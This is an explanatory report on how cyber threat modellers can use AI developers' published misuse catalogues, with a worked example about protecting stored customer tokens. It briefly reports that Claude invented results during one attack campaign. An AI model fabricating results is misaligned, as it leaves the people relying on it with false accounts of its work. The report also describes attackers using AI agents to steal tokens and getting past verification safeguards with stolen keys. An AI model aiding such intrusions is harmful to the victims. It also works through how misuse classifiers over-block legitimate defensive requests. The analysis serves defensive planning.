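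OpenAI banned the accounts of Chinese-language phishing operators and noted an overlap with a group that Volexity had described. The operators were probably UTA0388, or part of the same activity. If so, Volexity, which saw the attacks, and OpenAI, which saw the prompts, both concluded that the group used AI. That makes this one of the better-confirmed cases, although it doesn't establish how much the group gained from using AI.

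### What publishers gain and risk

AI companies have an interest in appearing powerful and vigilant. Forrester defends their reports but also calls them marketing, because they show customers that the company detected the misuse, stopped it and improved its safeguards. The Stack reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. LeCun also had an interest, since Meta released open-weight models.

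The companies also want to avoid blame. If a model helped criminals steal data, the victims may ask why its owner did not stop the criminals sooner. A company can protect itself by emphasising the requests its model refused, describing the model's help as minor, or leaving out cases it noticed too late.

These interests probably distort different parts of a report. A company could exaggerate how new an attack was or how much of it the AI carried out in order to appear powerful, and understate the number of victims or how long it took to notice the attack in order to avoid blame. A modeller can give more weight to statements that go against the publisher's interest. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude invented results during the GTG-1002 campaign, which made Claude look less capable, and that an activist had used stolen keys for a month, which made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

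Claims about competitors need particular care. In its September report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of copying Claude, and it would benefit commercially if governments acted against them. CyberScoop reports that three US agencies made a similar accusation in the same week. This makes Anthropic's accusation somewhat more credible, but the agencies may have used evidence from the American companies that made the original complaints.

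Security firms can gain from alarming claims too, because they sell protection. Their researchers may also prefer to dismiss an AI company's findings that suggest existing products are no longer enough. A publisher's interest is therefore a reason to look for outside evidence, but it doesn't show whether a particular claim is false.

### The ransomware claim

A working paper from MIT Sloan, a business school, and the security firm Safe Security shows how a large count can mislead. It stated that 80.83% of recorded ransomware events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". Magonia's *A.I. Cybersecurity Tool Marketing* reports that Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", saying that it listed almost every major ransomware group as an AI user without evidence, which did not match what he saw when tracking them. It also reports that Marcus Hutchins, another security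 researcher, said he had laughed at the title, and that MIT Sloan then removed references to the paper from a public article, explaining that the paper was being updated after recent reviews.

The 80.83% figure represents about 2,260 incidents from a large sample of roughly 2,800, but its wording classifies the attackers rather than the attacks. Suppose a group carries out 300 ransomware attacks in a year and once asks a chatbot to translate a ransom note. If the researchers label the group as an AI user and count everything it did, that one request adds 300 attacks to the total. The paper's title makes a stronger claim by calling the attacks "AI-driven".

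A defensible count would need a rule for deciding whether AI played a part in each attack, and a category for unknown cases. Most ransomware incidents would probably go into that category, because investigators rarely see how the criminals wrote their software or messages. Two analysts applying the rule to the same incidents should also get similar answers. Guru and colleagues do better on this point in their study of banned accounts because they code specific actions using a public scheme, although outsiders can't repeat the coding without Anthropic's logs.

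### Thirteen thousand threat reports

The problem of partial views is much older than AI. Suarez-Roman and colleagues measured it in 13,308 public threat reports from the past two decades. They gathered the reports from ten collections, but more than three-quarters came from a single archive. They then used OpenAI's o3 model to extract the publisher, threat actor, motive, victims' countries and sectors, and any techniques and indicators from each report.

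The researchers cleaned the names, reducing 2,538 publisher names to 1,626 and 4,241 threat-actor names to 2,722. They treated two names as the same actor if at least three of five published alias lists agreed. Two experts checked the model's answers on 100 reports, and it scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missed answers. The model sometimes added true information that was not in the report, such as the identity of an unnamed victim. The researchers counted these additions as errors because they wanted to know what publishers had written.

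The main analysis used 9,359 reports about specific campaigns, actors, malware or indicators. It compared what different publishers had recorded about the same threat actors, including the countries and sectors they attacked, their motives and their techniques. It measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. If two firms each record ten facts about a group and four are the same, they have 16 different facts between them, and the overlap is 4/16, or 25%.

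| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Average overlap among the 30 largest publishers | 23.4% |
| Average overlap among all publishers | 1.3% |
| Threat actors that appear only once | 55% |
| Share of threat actors covered by the ten largest publishers together | 30.7% |
| Share of country and sector combinations covered by the same ten | 75.4% |

For the 100 most frequently reported actors, the single best publisher typically supplied less than 30% of the recorded facts, so a reader who relied on one publisher would usually miss most of them. A reader needed more than 14 publishers to find nearly all the facts.

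The figures probably make the reporting look more fragmented than it is. Many of the 1,626 publishers are small, and about 40% name no threat actor, which helps explain the 1.3%. The rule for merging names was also strict. If only two of the five lists connected a pair of names, the same group could remain in the data as two actors, each perhaps appearing once. Suarez-Roman and colleagues acknowledge that treating names differently could overturn their findings about overlap.

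Missing reports also reduce the measured overlap. When the researchers checked leading publishers' output for 2021, their collection contained 217 of 376 relevant reports, or 57.7%. Suppose two firms each wrote one report on every campaign, and the collection captured 57.7% of each firm's reports at random. It would have both reports for 33% of the campaigns and at least one for 82%, so the measured overlap would be about 41% even though the firms had covered the same campaigns. The real effect is probably smaller, since large firms often write about the same actor more than once.

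The reports also cover the world unevenly. Most of the publishers are commercial, many are Western, and 96% of the reports are in English. The reports record 1,309 attacks on the United States, about three times as many as on Ukraine, which comes second. All the recorded attacks on Laos and Uzbekistan were espionage, and Suarez-Roman and colleagues conclude that espionage is often the main threat to smaller or developing countries. But criminals surely attack people in Laos too, and Western firms may have few customers there to report it.

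Victims who can't pay are easy to overlook for the same reason. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay argued in *A tale of two cybers* (2021) that commercial threat reports neglect attacks on civil society because security firms focus on sophisticated threats to prominent victims. AI companies may partly correct this bias, since they can see a request to attack a dissident who has never hired a security firm. OpenAI's phishing case, for instance, included targets linked to critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

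The study provides little direct evidence about AI because its coverage of recent years is poor. The number of recorded campaigns falls from 1,598 in 2022 to 79 in 2024 and six in 2025. The researchers attribute the decline to the availability of their sources, so it is not evidence that cyberattacks became rarer as AI agents arrived.

### Microsoft's view of the hotel campaign

Among Anthropic's September cases, the best outside evidence is for the one on GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor. In July 2026, before Anthropic published its account, Microsoft (2026) described attacks on travellers through the Wi-Fi networks of hotels and similar venues in several countries. It attributed them to Storm-2945, which it considers part of Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic later wrote that Microsoft's report covered the method of theft and malware delivery that GTG-20006 had used.

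Anthropic's and Microsoft's accounts agree on several details. Anthropic found that the actor had broken into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. Microsoft noticed similar equipment and management systems across the affected networks, and suspected that the attackers had access to services that many venues shared. Both companies also described malware that stopped a victim's security software from updating. Microsoft examined the malware and the attackers' control panel, so the evidence for the campaign doesn't depend on Claude's logs alone.

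The confirmation is weaker for the use of AI. Microsoft says it observed the actor using AI to support "a significant portion" of the operations, but it is more cautious in its technical analysis, where it writes that the tidy style and detailed comments in one program suggest that its author "might have" used AI. Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so some of what it knew about the actor's AI use may have come from them. Microsoft saw the actor revise one piece of malware rapidly, which fits Anthropic's account of agents that rebuilt programs that had been detected, but a team of programmers working quickly could produce the same pattern.

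Security firms disagreed about who was behind similar activity. CPO Magazine reports that ReliaQuest linked a similar hotel campaign to APT28, which belongs to Russian military intelligence. Microsoft attributed its campaign to Midnight Blizzard, also known as APT29, which belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service, but it cites ReliaQuest's findings as describing part of the same activity. A modeller who sorted the reports by actor could easily enter one campaign twice, under two agencies.

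### Breach investigations, national figures and forums

Investigators who respond to break-ins can see what happened to the victim without relying on an AI company, but they have trouble telling whether AI was involved. According to Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026), the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack depended on new AI capabilities or on conventional methods. Incident records are therefore better for estimating how many attacks succeed than what share used AI.

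In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) describes attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This agrees with the AI companies' recent cases, in which attackers mostly used familiar techniques. The use of open models and resold access also supports the suspicion that the companies' catalogues miss many attacks, since both are among the catalogues' main blind spots.

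Figures from Japan also show an increase. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Better detection by AI companies can't explain this increase, because the regulator counted all such breaches, not only those involving AI.

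AI is a suspected cause of many of the Japanese breaches, but the count alone can't establish that. One flaw in a widely used product could have exposed hundreds of organisations, or a break-in at a single supplier could have led many of its customers to file reports. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would need to know how many reports came from the same incident and how the attackers got in. For now, the figures are good evidence that reported breaches rose suddenly, but much weaker evidence of how much AI contributed.

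Criminal forums are another source that doesn't depend on the AI companies' logs of misuse. Google's research on forum advertisements and *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the study of uncensored models, both describe a trade in AI services for criminals. This is useful evidence of demand among people who may avoid the large providers. But forums over-represent sellers, boasters and beginners with questions, while established groups can discuss their methods in private, as Conti did before someone leaked its messages. The number of posts is also a poor measure of use, because it may even fall once AI becomes too ordinary to discuss.

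### Sources that share the same evidence

Some sources appear to agree because they use the same data. Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report* is a widely used source on how breaches happen, and Anthropic worked with Verizon to include findings from 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned in the report's 2026 edition. A modeller who cited both companies for these findings on how attackers use AI would count the same sample twice. Verizon's findings from investigated breaches can still serve as a separate check on other parts of a threat model.

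Public databases create the same risk. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* cites the same source, apparently Anthropic's report, for every technique it lists for GTG-1002. MITRE decided for itself how to code the campaign, but it didn't investigate the intrusions separately. Its entry is useful for comparing the case with others but adds no evidence that the events took place.

Errors can also enter when others retell a case. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a handful, but CyberScoop's article opened by saying the group had used Claude to breach at least 30. The *GTG-1002* entry in Malpedia, a public malware database, gives the campaign's length as 18 months, while MITRE dates it to September 2025. Anyone who collected these descriptions automatically might record one campaign as several. When summaries conflict, the modeller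 should go back to the original report and count the case once.

### Estimating how many attackers are missing

Ecologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then take a second catch and see how many already have a mark. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate a hidden population from two overlapping lists:

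N = n₁n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total.

Suppose one company lists 60 attack groups, another lists 40, and 12 groups are on both lists. The first company found 12 of the second company's 40 groups, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all groups, there would be 200 in total. The two lists contain 88 different groups, so 112 would be missing from both.

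The calculation works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a group more or less likely to appear on the other. At least one of the companies must also be roughly equally likely to discover every group, and the analyst has to recognise every group that appears on both lists. The table shows how the estimate changes when these conditions fail, with the true total fixed at 200.

| What happens | Matches | Estimated total |
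|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent, and the analyst recognises every match | 12 | 200 |
| Tips from the first company account for 12 additional matches on the second company's list | 24 | 100 |
| Half of the matching groups have different names that nobody connects | 6 | 400 |
| The analyst recognises only one match | 1 | 2,400 |

AI companies and security firms regularly share information about attackers, which adds matches and makes the estimated total too low. When attackers use different accounts and names with each company, matches are missed and the estimate is too high. These errors could partly cancel out, but nobody knows how large either one is, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

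Companies are most likely to recognise a match between their lists when they have shared information, and that sharing makes the lists unsuitable for the simple formula. OpenAI, for example, connected its "A2Z" case to Anthropic's only through Anthropic's published report. Microsoft's Storm-2945 and Anthropic's GTG-20006 can also be connected, after the two companies cooperated on an investigation.

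Attackers' choice of model can also distort the estimate. If one group uses only Claude and another only Gemini, neither can appear in both companies' logs, however good the monitoring is. The small overlap would then suggest a huge hidden population, even though it was small because the companies had different customers. With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of the dependence between them, but they still need to match attackers reliably across lists. Company lists, however many there are, would not show how many attackers run open-weight models entirely on their own machines.

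## How should a threat modeller use a catalogue?

A catalogue can show that a kind of attack has happened. Showing that the attack is common or growing takes more evidence, and a catalogue can almost never show that nobody is carrying it out. A threat modeller therefore has to separate these kinds of claims before using them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| This has happened | One well-documented case | AI agents took sign-in tokens belonging to more than 40 companies |
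| This is common | A known rule for which attempts enter the catalogue | The share of banned accounts that sought help with malware |
| This is growing | The same detection and coding throughout the period | The rising share of higher-risk accounts |
| This does not happen | Nearly complete detection of everyone who could do it | No malicious cyber activity on Anthropic's strongest models |

A case is well documented if the record shows what the attacker did, not only what they typed. One criminal in Anthropic's September 2026 report broke into two companies and extorted them, and also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to them. A threat model should include the intrusions as established events and the rewards only as a claim.

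More cases don't show that an attack is common if the publisher chose them for being unusual. Anthropic's report gives no broader figures on the scale of the misuse the company detects, as Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, so nobody can calculate a share from it. Guru and colleagues explain how they selected their 832 accounts, so a modeller can use their percentages, provided the modeller states which accounts they cover. For example, 67% of the accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse, and knew enough about to classify, were used to seek help with malware.

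### What an absence can show

Suppose that none of the 832 accounts shows some behaviour. If a share p of such accounts behave this way, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^832. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^832 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 832 ≈ 0.36%

The behaviour could therefore still occur in up to about one in 280 accounts. This limit applies to accounts recorded in the same way, not to attackers. If attackers who behave this way are a tenth as likely to be recorded as others, the selection formula raises the limit to about 3.5% of attackers. If they are never recorded, there is no limit. The calculation also assumes that the accounts are independent. If the 832 accounts belonged to only 200 people, the limit would be 3/200, or 1.5%.

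Low counts need similar care. Guru and colleagues note that cloud attacks were much less common in the data than their real-world importance would suggest. A company that dropped cloud attacks from its threat model because of the low count would have been badly prepared for the cloud intrusions Anthropic described three months later.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or Mythos. Safeguards are one possible reason. Another is that Fable 5 became available only on 9 June (The Hacker News, 2026), so the public had access to it for about 12 weeks of the nine months covered. Anthropic may also need more time to discover attacks from the last few weeks.

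Fable 5 passes flagged requests about hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. An attacker who chose Fable might therefore have received Opus's answers, and Anthropic's records could list the attempt as misuse of Opus. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described Fable 5 at its launch as a version of Mythos that would be blocked from cybersecurity tasks. A lack of attempts to misuse a model with this restriction is weak evidence of what attackers would do without it.

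Mythos 5 lacks the restriction, but few people can use it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Anthropic at first limited it to Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders that had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200. Even with perfect detection, finding no misuse among 200 partners would be compatible with misuse by up to 1.5% of such partners. It would also provide almost no evidence about criminals, whom Anthropic tries to keep out.

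The remaining possibility is that attacks went undetected. Anthropic could measure how often this happens by having staff imitate attackers on Fable and publishing the share of attempts that its investigators noticed. It could also publish how many requests Fable passed to Opus and how many of those were malicious. Until then, the threat model should say something like "no known attacks under current safeguards", which is a much weaker claim than "attackers don't use the strongest models".

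### A company that holds its customers' tokens

Suppose a company sells scheduling software to 300 businesses. Each customer lets the software read its calendar and sales records. For each connection, the company stores an access token, a piece of data that lets the software read those records without asking for a password every time. Anyone who steals the tokens may be able to enter the customers' accounts.

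The most relevant case is GTG-50014, Anthropic's label for the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. The three-hour takeover of a victim's cloud systems and the 34-hour theft of more than 2,100 sets of tokens were separate intrusions. The affiliate that took the tokens also reached roughly 200 customers of a software provider. Anthropic describes a third intrusion, which began with cross-site scripting and ended with the theft of data from thousands of a software vendor's customers. Claude helped the attacker understand the vendor's systems and build tools for exporting data in bulk.

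A modeller who merged these intrusions would get an attack that takes three hours and reaches thousands of customers, which Anthropic did not report.

None of the seven archetypes from Rodriguez and colleagues describes theft from a supplier's customers. A scenario from Murray and colleagues fits better because it follows criminals who buy login details, steal data and demand money. The modeller can extend that scenario with a phase in which the attacker moves from the company to its customers.

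The next step is to write down the model's assumptions about each phase and label each one "observed", "inferred" or "guessed". "Observed" means that attackers have done this somewhere, "inferred" means that the modeller has applied a known case to this company, and "guessed" means that there is no useful data.

| Phase or quantity | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Attackers search public apps and code for login details left there by mistake | Observed |
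| Getting in | Leaked login details, phishing or a flaw in the website could each be enough | Inferred |
| Taking control | One developer's token could lead to control of the company's cloud systems in three hours | Inferred |
| Taking tokens | AI agents can take tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Observed |
| Reaching customers | The stolen tokens would open most customers' accounts | Inferred |
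| Demanding money | The attacker threatens to publish the company's data and its customers' data | Observed |
| Chance of getting in | 20% through leaked login details, 20% through phishing and 10% through the website | Guessed |

Murray and colleagues include a phase only if failure there would defeat the whole attack. This keeps a model manageable, but it could leave out how the attacker keeps access, since someone who has already copied the tokens may not need to return. The modeller should still note that the GTG-50014 attackers created new login details to keep their access when a victim replaced the stolen ones, because replacing only the tokens known to be stolen could leave the attacker inside.

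The attacker can try all three ways in and needs only one to work. If each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of a break-in is 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9), or about 42%. Completely blocking the use of leaked login details would still leave a 28% chance of a break-in through the other two.

### Attacker speed and response time

The damage depends on how long the attacker has between taking control and losing access to the tokens:

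customers reached = customers per hour × (response time − time to take control)

The result can't be lower than zero or higher than 300. Response time here runs from when the attacker gets in, not when someone notices, until the company has revoked every token.

The modeller can set a range for the attacker's speed by comparing GTG-50014 with an earlier theft. In 2025, attackers stole tokens from Salesloft, a software company whose Drift chatbot connected to its customers' other systems. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that the theft affected up to 700 customers between 8 and 18 August, or about three an hour. The GTG-50014 affiliate took tokens for 40 organisations in 34 hours, or about 1.2 an hour. The two rates measure slightly different things, but they give no reason to assume that AI raises the number of customers reached per hour.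 The three-hour takeover is better evidence for a short time to take control.

The table uses these rates for the slow and middle attackers. The fast attacker's time to take control comes from GTG-50014, and the other values are guesses.

| Attacker | Hours to take control | Customers per hour | Reached with a 4-hour response | 24-hour response | 72-hour response | 12-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
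| Fast | 3 | 10 | 10 | 210 | 300 | 300 |
| Middle | 12 | 3 | 0 | 36 | 180 | 300 |
| Slow | 72 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 259 |

A 12-day response is not an extreme assumption. According to a timeline from ADGM, an Abu Dhabi financial centre, Salesloft and its partner Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the data theft began. *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, by the law firm McDermott, reports that the attackers already had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June.

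This also affects how long a company should keep its logs. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes INFORM, a scheme for assessing security programmes. Under data collection, its *Defensive Measures* lists keeping logs for at least 90 days. On 20 August, 90 days of logs would have reached back only to late May, so a company in Salesloft's position could have lost the evidence of a break-in that began in March.

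### Ranking the defences

To compare defences, suppose that 30% of attackers are fast, 50% are medium-speed and 20% are slow, and that the company now takes 72 hours to respond. A break-in would then reach 180 customers on average (0.3 × 300 + 0.5 × 180). Multiplying by the 42% chance of a break-in gives an average of about 76 customers per attempt.

| Defence | Chance of a break-in | Customers reached per break-in | Customers reached per attempt |
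|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42% | 180 | 76 |
| Find and replace all leaked login details | 28% | 180 | 50 |
| Respond within 24 hours | 42% | 81 | 34 |
| Store tokens where 60% of intruders can't reach them | 42% | 72 | 31 |
| Respond within four hours | 42% | 3 | 1 |

On these assumptions, a four-hour response is by far the best, but probably also the hardest to achieve. The company would need alerts for unusual bulk access to its tokens, someone on duty at night with the authority to act, and a way to revoke every token at once, including those not known to be stolen. After the Drift theft, Google advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

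The company would also have to tell its customers clearly what had happened. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, reports that Salesloft, in its 20 August notice, asked customers to reconnect their applications but did not mention that attackers had already stolen tokens. A customer who followed the instructions might not have known to check whether data had been taken.

The effort each defence requires matters as well as its effect. *From Insight to Impact* (Cunningham and Valenzuela, 2026) describes how INFORM scores improvements on both, and suggests starting with one or two that combine high defensive value with low effort. Searching the company's own public apps and code for leaked login details would be a sensible start, even though it comes last among the defences in the table. It takes little effort, and Anthropic found that most of the GTG-50014 intrusions began with compromised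 login details. One operator had searched 1.8 million Android apps for them.

Blocking the addresses that Anthropic published would rank lower still. MITRE CTID (2025) argues that attackers can easily change such indicators, while their behaviour is more stable and harder to change. The company should still search its old logs once for the addresses.

### Evidence that would change the ranking

The order depends heavily on how quickly the fast attackers work. Suppose that in a new case, an attacker takes control in one hour and then reaches 100 customers an hour, perhaps by copying all the tokens together. If the fast attackers in the model worked at this speed, they would reach all 300 customers by the time a four-hour response was complete. The four-hour response would leave 38 customers reached per attempt instead of one, while safer token storage would still leave 31, so the company should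 put storage first.

The company can also replace some of its guesses by testing itself. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest using evidence about attackers' use of AI to plan realistic exercises, in which a security team imitates a particular attacker. The team could start with one developer's token and measure how long it took to reach the customers' tokens, how soon anyone noticed and how long it took to revoke everything. If the token store were unreachable from a developer's account, the 60% figure would be too low for attacks that start this way, and storage would move up. If staff took two days to notice, a faster procedure for revoking tokens would achieve little until the alerts improved.

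More news stories about the same GTG-50014 intrusions should not change the threat model, and better estimates of how much AI helps attackers might not change the order of its priorities. The Salesloft theft affected hundreds of companies and does not appear to have depended on AI. This company would need protection from token theft even if AI gave attackers no help. Knowing more about AI would mainly help it decide how quickly to act and how many attempts to expect.

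### How developers use the records

An AI developer, unlike the software company, can change the model that attackers use or the monitoring around it. Misuse records can help the developer choose what to test, adjust its detection and decide which requests to restrict.

A developer could base a test on GTG-50014 by giving a model one token and having it find its way through an unfamiliar company's systems. A developer who designed tests only from DeepMind's seven archetypes might not think of this. Developers can also use the records to correct their idea of who the attackers are. The Frontier Model Forum found that developers' thresholds for dangerous hacking abilities mostly concern help for people with little skill and attacks that AI carries out alone, and generally don't address what highly skilled, well-resourced groups could do with the same models. GTG-20006, the suspected Russian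 espionage group, is a reason to test what such groups could do too.

Anthropic's response to its study of 832 accounts illustrates the other two uses. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk attackers and expanded its use of probes, which look for signs of misuse in a model's internal activity rather than in its text. It is also developing ways to detect the agentic misuse that ATT&CK doesn't describe.

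On its most capable models, Anthropic now blocks some requests as they arrive, including requests to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk. Higher-risk requests for help with activities that both attackers and defenders need go through its Cyber Verification Program instead, so that defenders can continue their work.

A developer who blocked every suspicious request could end up blocking mostly legitimate ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 100,000 security-related requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the legitimate ones. It would flag 95 malicious requests and 999 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten flagged requests would be legitimate. A developer may accept blocking some legitimate requests for ransomware, because few people have a good reason to ask for it. The same policy would stop a great deal of defensive work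 if it were applied to requests for help finding weaknesses in a network.

An attacker could get around verification by using a verified defender's stolen key, and the attackers in Anthropic's cases often used stolen keys. Anthropic would still need to watch for sudden changes in how a verified customer behaves.

It is also unclear how much of this Anthropic did because of the study. Guru and colleagues list Project Glasswing among the measures, but Anthropic had announced it two months before they published, and concern about Mythos Preview's abilities would have been enough reason for it. They also do not report how much misuse the new measures prevented or how many legitimate requests were blocked. The account is therefore a useful example of how to apply misuse records, but not evidence that the resulting safeguards work.

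Developers can also learn from one another's records. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities (*FMF Information-Sharing*). If one developer finds attackers using its model to export customers' tokens, others can look for the same behaviour before it appears in a public report.

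### Past attacks and current models

A catalogue lags behind current models. When Anthropic published its latest cases in September 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three months, but none of the cyber cases involved them. *Behold Mythos!*, a review of the two models' release, lists cybersecurity among the fields in which they had the top results.

Tests can go out of date as quickly as catalogues. Rodriguez and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.0 Flash did, so a modeller needs both a recent catalogue and recent tests.

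| | Tests suggest that current models can do it | Tests suggest that they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have done it with AI | Defend against it now | Check whether people helped the AI or the test was unrealistic |
| No known attacker has done it with AI | Prepare, and estimate when attackers will get such a model | Give it low priority and test the next model |

For the software company, a useful test would measure how quickly a current model gets from one developer's token to control of a simulated cloud system. If Mythos 5 did it in 20 minutes, the company would not have to assume that criminals could do so today, since few people outside Project Glasswing have access to the model, but it should plan for the possibility. CyberScoop, reporting on a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, noted that restricted models are often followed by free, open-source ones with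 similar abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind. If that gap holds, criminals could have a model like Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027, so the company should already be working on safer token storage.

### Comparison with published guidance

This procedure resembles guidance that the Frontier Model Forum published in February 2026. The Forum advises developers to set out the steps of an attack, state their assumptions, describe detailed scenarios, find the phases where AI would help most and link each threat to a test. It also advises them to update their threat models when new incidents or threat intelligence appear.

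The Forum says that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure. That suits a developer deciding whether to release a model, because the worst attack may never have happened, in which case no catalogue would contain it. A software company with a limited budget has more reason to begin with recorded attacks on similar companies. The Forum also asks for clear assumptions, and marking each one as observed, inferred or guessed makes it easier to see which ones to revise when a new case appears.

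Murray and colleagues' method takes more work because it needs a baseline without AI. The software company skipped the baseline because it wanted to rank its defences, not measure uplift. An insurer or government that needed to estimate expected losses from AI would have to include it.

INFORM is closer to the work of an ordinary security team. It treats defence as a continuous cycle of gathering intelligence, improving protection and testing the result. MITRE CTID's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* rates intelligence by its depth, its relevance to the organisation and its age, with levels for the past year, month and week. On this scale, Anthropic's September report is old by December, and it starts at the lowest level of relevance because it is freely available. MITRE CTID allows that a public report may still be highly relevant, and this one clearly is for a company that holds customers' tokens.

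These ratings don't measure whether a catalogue is representative. A company could receive a detailed report about its own industry within a week, act on it the same day and still be wrong about how common the attack is. MITRE CTID calls INFORM a hypothesis and expects to revise it as people use it. A rating for how the publisher selected its cases would be a useful addition.
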